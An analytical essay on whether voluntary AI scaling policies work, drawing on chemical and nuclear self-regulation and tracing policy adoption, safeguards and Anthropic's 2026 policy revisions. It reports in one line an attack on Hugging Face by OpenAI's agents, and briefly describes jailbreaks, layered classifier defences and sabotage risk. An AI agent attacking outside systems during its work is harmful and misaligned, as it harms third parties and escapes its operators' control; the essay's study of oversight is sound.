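In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used a public register in which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. For 1987 to 1996, they weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the total with what would be expected of a plant of the same size in the same industry. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

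Members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found some evidence that members improved more slowly. Releases were falling across the industry, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress even if the programme had contributed nothing to it.

The likely explanation is free-riding. A company could join and benefit from the programme's good name without spending much on its plants, and the association did nothing to stop it. Other explanations remain possible. Membership was voluntary, and companies with the most difficult problems may have had the most reason to join. The programme may also have pushed non-members to improve, for example because members expected more of their suppliers, which would make the difference between the two groups look smaller.

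Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed results. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) used data from 1988 to 2001 and methods meant to account for which firms chose to join. They found that members' plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But in a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that the programme reduced accidents by more than two-thirds.

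One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion is sudden and public. It destroys the company's own equipment, kills its own workers and embarrasses every other member, while steady pollution does much less harm to the company that causes it. If so, voluntary codes work best where a company already has strong reasons to be careful.

Under the early Responsible Care programme, as under the scaling policies, companies wrote the rules, judged their own compliance and faced no set penalty for breaking them. A disaster at one AI company could turn the public against the others, as Bhopal turned it against the chemical industry. Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, which makes it harder for a careless one to go unnoticed while benefiting from the group's good reputation.

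The law required both members and non-members of the programme to report their releases to the register in the same form. Without those figures, nobody could have shown that the programme was failing. There is no comparable register of dangerous capabilities, safeguards or near misses at AI companies.

### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the accident threatened the future of every nuclear plant in the country. By the end of the year, the utilities that ran those plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another, and every American nuclear operator joined.

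*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works. The title refers to the risk that one operator's accident could close all the operators' plants. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching how people work, then discusses its findings with the plant's managers. INPO grades each plant from 1 to 5 and keeps the grade confidential. However, the heads of all the utilities meet every year and learn how the others have done, so a chief executive whose plant has a poor grade has to face his peers.

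Insurance adds a financial penalty. The utilities insure their plants through a company they own jointly, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every other reactor operator to contribute if the harm to the public from an accident exceeds the responsible operator's own insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can go further and close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO had little effect until the NRC used this power. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's senior management was to blame, and the top executives soon left.

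Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the decade after INPO began its work. How much INPO contributed is hard to know, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and every operator joined INPO, which left no comparison group. Rees relies on interviews and the histories of particular plants, which are better evidence of how the pressure worked than of how much safety it added.

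Frontier AI developers share the fear that led to INPO, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But they lack most of what made enforcement possible there. They have no joint insurer that can charge a careless company more, no law that makes them pay for one another's accidents, and no American regulator that licenses their training runs.

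AI developers are also direct competitors. In INPO's early years, most utilities had a monopoly in their own area and could pass the cost of safety on to customers, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran their plants. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but noted that oil companies compete with one another and guard their technology much more closely than nuclear utilities do. AI developers would have the same problem, because letting rivals inspect their work would reveal the methods their lead depends on. Independent evaluators such as METR avoid part of that problem, but they cannot raise a company's insurance premiums or summon its chief executive before his peers.

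## Did other developers copy the policies, and did their conduct change?

Eleven companies published scaling policies after Anthropic did, and several leading developers adopted similar protections against biological misuse. But the policies differ greatly in what they promise, and some large developers have no such policy. The clearest case of a company pausing work because its own policy required it didn't come until August 2026, when OpenAI did so.

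### How the documents spread

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul. At the summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies.

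The signatories promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, to explain how they would keep their models below it, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Seoul text was itself a conditional pause commitment, because the signatories also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

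| Date | Companies publishing a policy |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| Mid-2024 | Magic (an American start-up), Naver (South Korea) |
| Early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere (Canada), G42 (United Arab Emirates), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI |

Four more companies have signed the commitments since Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) counts twelve with published policies. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing by then: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its own devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Mistral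 and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they and Z.ai signed a separate set from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Signatories promise to set "realistic safety risk baselines", assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk areas, and test their systems with simulated attacks. None of the three has published a policy explaining how it would do this. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI did publish a framework, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

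### What the policies promise

METR's December 2025 comparison shows which elements each policy contained:

| Company | Capability thresholds | When to test | Safeguards for release | When to halt release | When to halt development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
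| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI promised at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain, but METR found no conditions in their policies for halting development.

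A "yes" in the last column can also cover very different commitments. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot adequately reduce, and to wait until its safeguards are good enough. G42 promises to pause if it cannot reach the required level of security. Nvidia mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't say when that would be. Google DeepMind's language is much looser than an explicit promise to stop. It gives examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable, including when the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the dangers.

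Some companies' policies also let them avoid a halt. At OpenAI, an internal safety group can recommend against a release, but the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

xAI took a different approach and set numerical limits for release. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase such as "acceptable risk", but a number can also be lenient. A model that was dishonest 49 percent of the time would pass.

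Several companies have changed their policies since METR's comparison. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. One of its reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The timing only partly supports this. Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions of their policies in April 2026, two months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, but OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's withdrawal.

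### The race to the top

Anthropic explains the spread of good practices as a "race to the top". According to Amodei, other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. He says responsible practices also attract talented people, which pressures competitors to match them.

His main example is recruitment, where new employees tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it.

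Amodei also sees a tension in the strategy. The leading company has the most influence over the others, but by staying in the lead it speeds up the whole field.

Amodei's account of recruitment is hard to check because he names neither the practices nor the companies. It is also most plausible for practices that job applicants can see. A researcher with two offers can quickly compare the companies' published policies, but would struggle to find out which company tests its models more carefully. Competition for staff may therefore lead companies to copy each other's published policies more than their conduct.

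The dates suggest that governments had more influence over the later adopters. Seven of the twelve policies appeared in early 2025, around the deadline set at Seoul. Competition for recruits would not explain why Amazon, Microsoft and G42 all published their policies at about the same time.

Like the earlier policies, the Seoul commitments include thresholds, safeguards and a promise to stop if the safeguards fall short. Anthropic had promoted its approach to the British government in 2023. Its policy may therefore have influenced the later companies mainly through governments, one of the routes METR originally hoped for.

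Regulation has since become another reason for developers to publish policies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published their policies before the Seoul summit, copied Anthropic or drew on ideas that all three shared. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did Paul Christiano, who helped to design scaling policies. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic published its policy, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other organisations jointly proposed testing models for extreme risks and using the results to decide whether to train and release them. In July 2023, seven companies, including these three, made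 voluntary safety commitments to the White House. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might well have written similar policies without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later and without such explicit promises to pause.

Karnofsky has become less confident that companies compete over the wording of their policies. He now thinks it more likely that many companies adopt policies, a few with committed employees follow the spirit of them, and the others then feel pressure to match those few. If he is right, a race to the top is most likely to show up in the companies' safeguards.

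### Protection against biological weapons

Biological misuse is the best test, because several companies set similar thresholds for it. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI's was a model that could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat. G42's threshold referred to someone with only introductory experience of biology.

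Anthropic's main worry was jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. In October 2024, Anthropic described a plan for dealing with them in four layers:

- Access controls let the company relax its safeguards for vetted users, such as safety testers.
- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read each request and the answer as it appears, and can step in at once.
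- Slower monitoring uses a simple model to scan conversations and a more capable one to examine anything suspicious.
- A rapid response process finds and patches new jailbreaks.

Early in 2025, Anthropic tested a version of the classifiers against thousands of automatically generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to about 4 percent, but increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24 percent.

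Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, and other companies took related steps over the next three months:

| Month in 2025 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic | Activated level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 |
| June | OpenAI | Set out stronger safeguards for models approaching its "High" threshold for biology |
| July | OpenAI | Treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached "High" and activated those safeguards |
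| August | Google | Reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for weapons of mass destruction, and applied extra safeguards |
| August | xAI | Published its limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions, alongside filters for biological and chemical requests |

Rivals matched Anthropic's conduct, at least in the sense that they adopted similar protection soon afterwards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted as a precaution, without firm evidence that its agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

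It is much less certain that Anthropic caused the others to act. OpenAI warned in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated its safeguards, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the June 2025 measures to the company's own framework. The leading companies' models were also improving at a similar pace and so were likely to reach similar thresholds at about the same time. Anthropic's example may still have made it harder for the others to do less.

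The practice also did not spread to every developer. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of many of their models, and classifiers are of little use once people can run a model on their own computers. The Future of Life Institute gave all four an F for how they assess risk. If one of their models becomes good enough at biology, a would-be attacker can avoid Anthropic's and OpenAI's protections by using it instead.

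Even the leading companies leave important work undone. The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trials for any of the flagship models it assessed in 2026. These trials compare how well people do with and without a model's help, and they are the most direct way to measure the danger.

The biological case is also weak evidence about whether rivals would match a pause. Each company could add safeguards and keep selling its models. The safeguards used some computing power and annoyed some customers, but they didn't require going months without a new product, as a pause could.

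### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like its scaling policy. Besides inventing the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to build them into its products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude used the same protection.

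These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. Karnofsky says the policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could track decisions that might endanger it. Anthropic also wrote a long report explaining why its safeguards met the standard. After that, when someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

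He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. More than nine months after activating the safeguards, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high.

Karnofsky calls the results on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work, which he considers good. It also led the company to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. He is not convinced that this was a better use of effort than broader protection against many kinds of attack.

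Staff were also unsure what the level 3 security standard required. It could be read as something Anthropic could meet without doing anything very ambitious, or as an ambitious standard that, in Karnofsky's view, was out of reach. He concludes that a public commitment works best when its target is difficult but achievable.

Karnofsky is not a neutral source, but his account is believable partly because he is frank about the failures.

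### How the companies score

Outside organisations have graded both the policies and the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, scores the twelve published policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

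A company that copied the best feature of every rival's policy would have scored 54 percent. The gap between that and companies' actual scores is evidence against a strong race to the top in the written policies, because the better provisions were public and companies had not adopted them. The gap was widest for governance, where the best available practices would have earned 75 percent and the median score was 20 percent. For example, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for managing these risks, and seven of the twelve policies gave internal auditors no role.

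Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause. Such wording makes it hard to show that a company has broken its promise. The scores cover only what companies wrote, though, and a company may do more or less than its policy requires. The standard is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods.

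The Future of Life Institute looks at conduct as well. For its 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, including safety tests and whistleblower protection. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Company | Published policy? | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
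| Anthropic | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 |

The four best companies all have policies, but having one is no guarantee of good conduct. xAI has published a policy and still scores below Z.ai and Alibaba, which have not. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. (The two Chinese companies owe much of their score to domestic regulation.)

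Progress can also reverse. In its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI and Z.ai with sharing more about how they assess risk, but considered the industry's outside reviews far from independent. Six months later, xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time, had not answered the institute's questionnaire.

These grades have limits too. The institute relies mostly on what companies disclose and cannot verify it, so a secretive company may look worse than it is. The experts each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute has also campaigned for a pause in AI development, so it is likely to judge companies harshly.

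*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the earlier White House commitments and found a similar divide. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, took the top six places, with an average of 74.4 percent. The companies that signed first, in July 2023, also did better than those that signed that September.

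Membership of the forum might help, since the forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. But the six members are also among the largest and most closely watched developers, and the study suggests that the first signatories' business practices may already have been closer to what they promised. If so, companies signed promises that suited them, and the scores overstate how much signing changed their conduct.

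### Late and missing reports

Promises to publish are the easiest to check, and companies have broken several of them. Most plainly, some Seoul signatories never produced a framework. xAI published only a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took six. In July 2025, it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report, and published the report the following month.

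Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had described the first release as experimental, replied that it was honouring them. The dispute shows that a company can keep a promise as it interprets it while others believe the promise has been broken.

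Anthropic has admitted to smaller lapses in its first year under the policy. It reported that it had completed one set of tests three days late, left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests, and designed tests in one area without the safety margin it had promised. It judged that none of these lapses had put its models' safety at much risk, though no outsider confirmed this. Few other developers have published a comparable list of their own failures.

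### Has a policy ever caused a pause?

No developer is known to have paused training because of its scaling policy before the summer of 2026. That could mean the policies worked, since companies had safeguards ready when they needed them, as Anthropic did in May 2025. It could also mean companies avoided conclusions that would have required them to stop.

The clearest case began on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

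OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and that this might be the first such commitment over cyber risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold.

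The pause was partial because work that met the new requirements could continue. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution that month. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes a broader slowdown to both Astra's abilities and an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That slowdown included a two-week halt to some training, according to *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026).

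Still, OpenAI tied the restrictions on Astra directly to a threshold it had published before it built the model, which is good evidence that a scaling policy can make a company hold back some of its own work. It is not evidence that companies match their rivals' restraint, because OpenAI was responding to its own test results.

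## Why did Anthropic withdraw its unilateral promise, and what replaced it?

Anthropic had given up its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did by the time OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a commitment to delay a model only in certain situations, depending on how close its competitors are and how careful they are being.

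### Earlier allowances for careless rivals

The idea that a careless rival might excuse a developer from pausing is as old as scaling policies. In 2023, METR suggested an escape clause that would let a developer keep scaling if it feared being overtaken by less careful companies, provided it said openly that scaling was no longer safe. Governments and the public would then at least know that the race had become dangerous.

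OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a clause with more conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

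Google DeepMind's wording was looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, which it has since revised, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar. That condition is not tied to any particular act by a rival, so outsiders would find it hard to tell when the company was relying on it.

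Under the clauses in METR's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's October 2024 policies, the developer keeps its safeguards unless it can justify an exception. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reversed that default. Anthropic may now continue unless it has strong evidence about its rivals that triggers a commitment to delay.

### Why the old policy became hard to keep

One of several practical reasons Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that its tests had stopped giving clear results. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but that didn't show whether they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic could still switch on its safeguards as a precaution, but it had little hope of persuading other companies and governments with such uncertain evidence.

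Anthropic had also expected more from governments. It knew in 2023 that one developer could not achieve some of the protections needed at higher levels of capability, and it hoped governments would be coordinating that work by the time models reached those levels. Instead, policymakers focused on competitiveness and economic growth, and the US federal government made little progress on safety.

This left Anthropic with standards it might be unable to meet. Anthropic gives the example of the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considers that level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have avoided the problem by defining its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this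 would have defeated the policy's purpose.

A critic can reply that the old promise was written for just this situation, and that an unreachable standard should have led Anthropic to pause rather than drop the promise. Anthropic answers that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes AI risk as a collective action problem, like the prisoner's dilemma. The total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and serve the public.

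The total risk depends on every developer, but how much one company's restraint reduces it depends on the type of risk. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model, so Anthropic's safeguards prevent much less harm once a careless rival has released one. With loss of control, however, each powerful model adds its own chance of disaster. If two companies' models each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be 19 percent, and a pause by one company would cut it to 10 percent.

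The new policy addresses this objection through disclosure. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from other developers' models. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are already dangerous, its risk report must compare Anthropic's protections with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve that report. Requiring the Trust's approval is a real check, stronger than the consultation it gets when the policy itself changes. However, the policy sets no maximum level of risk above which either body must refuse.

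The claim that careless developers would set the pace assumes that they would keep going at much the same speed, but they might slow down, because followers learn from the leader's products and feel pressure to keep up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead the race to more powerful AI leads others to join it. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured how much a pause by Anthropic would slow the others. Anthropic concedes in the policy that no careful developer has yet had to pause while careless ones pressed on, but it thought this situation likely and was preparing for it.

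Amodei also argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. That is a reason not to stop indefinitely, but a weaker reason to refuse a delay of a few months. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States has a large enough advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

How much a company loses by falling behind also depends on how long it pauses. A developer that starts training three months late can still sell and study its existing models. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can influence others without being in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to accept second or joint first place.

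More seriously, the argument has no obvious stopping point. As AI becomes more dangerous, safety research and influence over other companies become more valuable, and so does keeping up with competitors. A company that accepted this reasoning without limit would never pause alone, however great the danger. Amodei does write that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would convince him.

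Karnofsky's answer is based on his view that a commitment works best when the company can meet it. A promise that the company would probably abandon under pressure does little to restrain it. This is a good reason to write realistic commitments, but it would have been a stronger one in 2023, before other people had begun to rely on unrealistic commitments.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the conclusion. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, in the largest stock market launch on record. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to avoid an open-ended promise to stop making its product. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument is strongest when a careless rival has already caught up and the danger is misuse, and weakest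 when the company is well ahead and the danger is loss of control.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Mowshowitz says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic defends the change by saying it had always called the policy a living document, which its board could amend.

The policy's history supports the critics. When Anthropic loosened several rules in October 2024, it assured readers that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included that commitment in its opening sentence. Someone following the revisions closely could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would keep its central promise even though it might change the details.

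Anthropic openly acknowledged in the introduction to version 3.0 that the earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and that the new one does not. But it published the new version on the day it took effect, so people who had relied on the old one had no time to respond. Anthropic had the power to change the policy, but in doing so it broke a promise in the ordinary sense of the words.

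Critics also charge that Anthropic's retreat invites others to weaken their own commitments. The timing makes its effect so far uncertain, but the logic is worrying. If each leading company's restraint depends on what the others do, each can cite another's failings as its reason to carry on, much as governments waited for one another before raising their climate targets. Anthropic replies that conditional commitments may prevent a race to the bottom if developers take safety seriously and invest in showing others that they do.

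Critics also question whether a company can be called careful if it always keeps up with its competitors. Version 3.0 justifies staying in the race by contrasting responsible developers with those whose protections are weakest. But if the responsible developers match the others' speed, the least careful still set the pace, and the two groups differ only in safeguards that a company can add without slowing down. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so in his view spreading them doesn't justify racing. Anthropic can answer only by showing that the measures it takes regardless of its rivals are substantial.

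### What Anthropic plans to do regardless

Version 3.0 separates what the company intends to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do:

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its level 3 protections, or better ones | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
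| Help expert teams make weapons deadlier than any past pandemic or attack | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not do this |
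| Automate or dramatically accelerate research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and check its models' behaviour systematically | Make a strong argument that neither top-tier states, nor company insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for the less advanced biological weapons and for sabotage, though it doesn't guarantee this. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry, and its plan falls well short of the recommendations. They would probably require controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around, which Anthropic's plan doesn't promise.

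The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls public targets and "not hard commitments". Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one merely because it is going to miss it. In April 2026, it reported that it had met two of the first goals by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

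Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. This may be the most important change of principle. The earlier policy required the company to keep the risk from its models below an acceptable level. Now it has to explain why a given level of risk is worth taking, and a company can usually find benefits to cite.

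### When Anthropic must delay because of its rivals

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A of the policy. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
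| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it has done so |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it (this applies to all models) | Not necessarily |

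The definition of "highly capable" leaves out the case that scaling policies were first written for. In 2023, Anthropic would have had to stop training if a model could help make a biological weapon and the company's security was not ready. Appendix A does not commit Anthropic to any delay over a model that has this ability but cannot transform AI research.

The appendix also contains no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation METR worried about in 2023. This may well be the most common case, because one competitor without strong protections is enough to release Anthropic from its duty to match the others. If four competitors were close to building a highly capable model, and each had an 80 percent chance of having strong protections, the chance that all four did would be only 41 percent.

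When Anthropic is clearly ahead, the size of its lead limits how long it must delay. If it were four months ahead and could not show that its model was safe, it would have to hold back, but it could continue once a competitor had nearly caught up, even if the safety problem remained unsolved. Under the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader also waits for its rival, but the firms then keep pacing together. Anthropic would have to do that only if all its close competitors had strong protections.

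Anthropic decides for itself which scenario applies. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and will have to use its judgement.

The appendix makes a delay compulsory only if there is "clear" or "strong" evidence, so Anthropic is free to continue when it is unsure about its competitors. Since October 2024, it had treated doubt about dangerous capabilities in the opposite way, raising its safeguards whenever it could not rule a danger out. A competitor would find it hard to challenge Anthropic's judgement, and Anthropic would have an obvious incentive to conclude that the race was close.

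The appendix gives rivals some influence. A competitor that can demonstrate strong protections helps meet the conditions under which Anthropic must match them. The assessors now working inside OpenAI could eventually supply such evidence, but every other company close to building a highly capable model would have to provide it too.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. It still listed the July version, 3.4, as current on 2 December. The three situations in Appendix A and their requirements have not changed.

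Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The company described this as a clarification, because nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing. The addition shows willingness to pause, but a rival can't rely on it because it names no event that would oblige Anthropic to stop.

Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and required its approval of the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new biological weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

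Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reduces scrutiny inside the company in one way. Anthropic used to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic explained that some details had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose each time it removes something from a public report.

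The most consequential revisions were to the automated research threshold, because it determines which models count as highly capable. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either the growth of AI's abilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the growth of abilities, and version 3.4 described two ways to meet the threshold.

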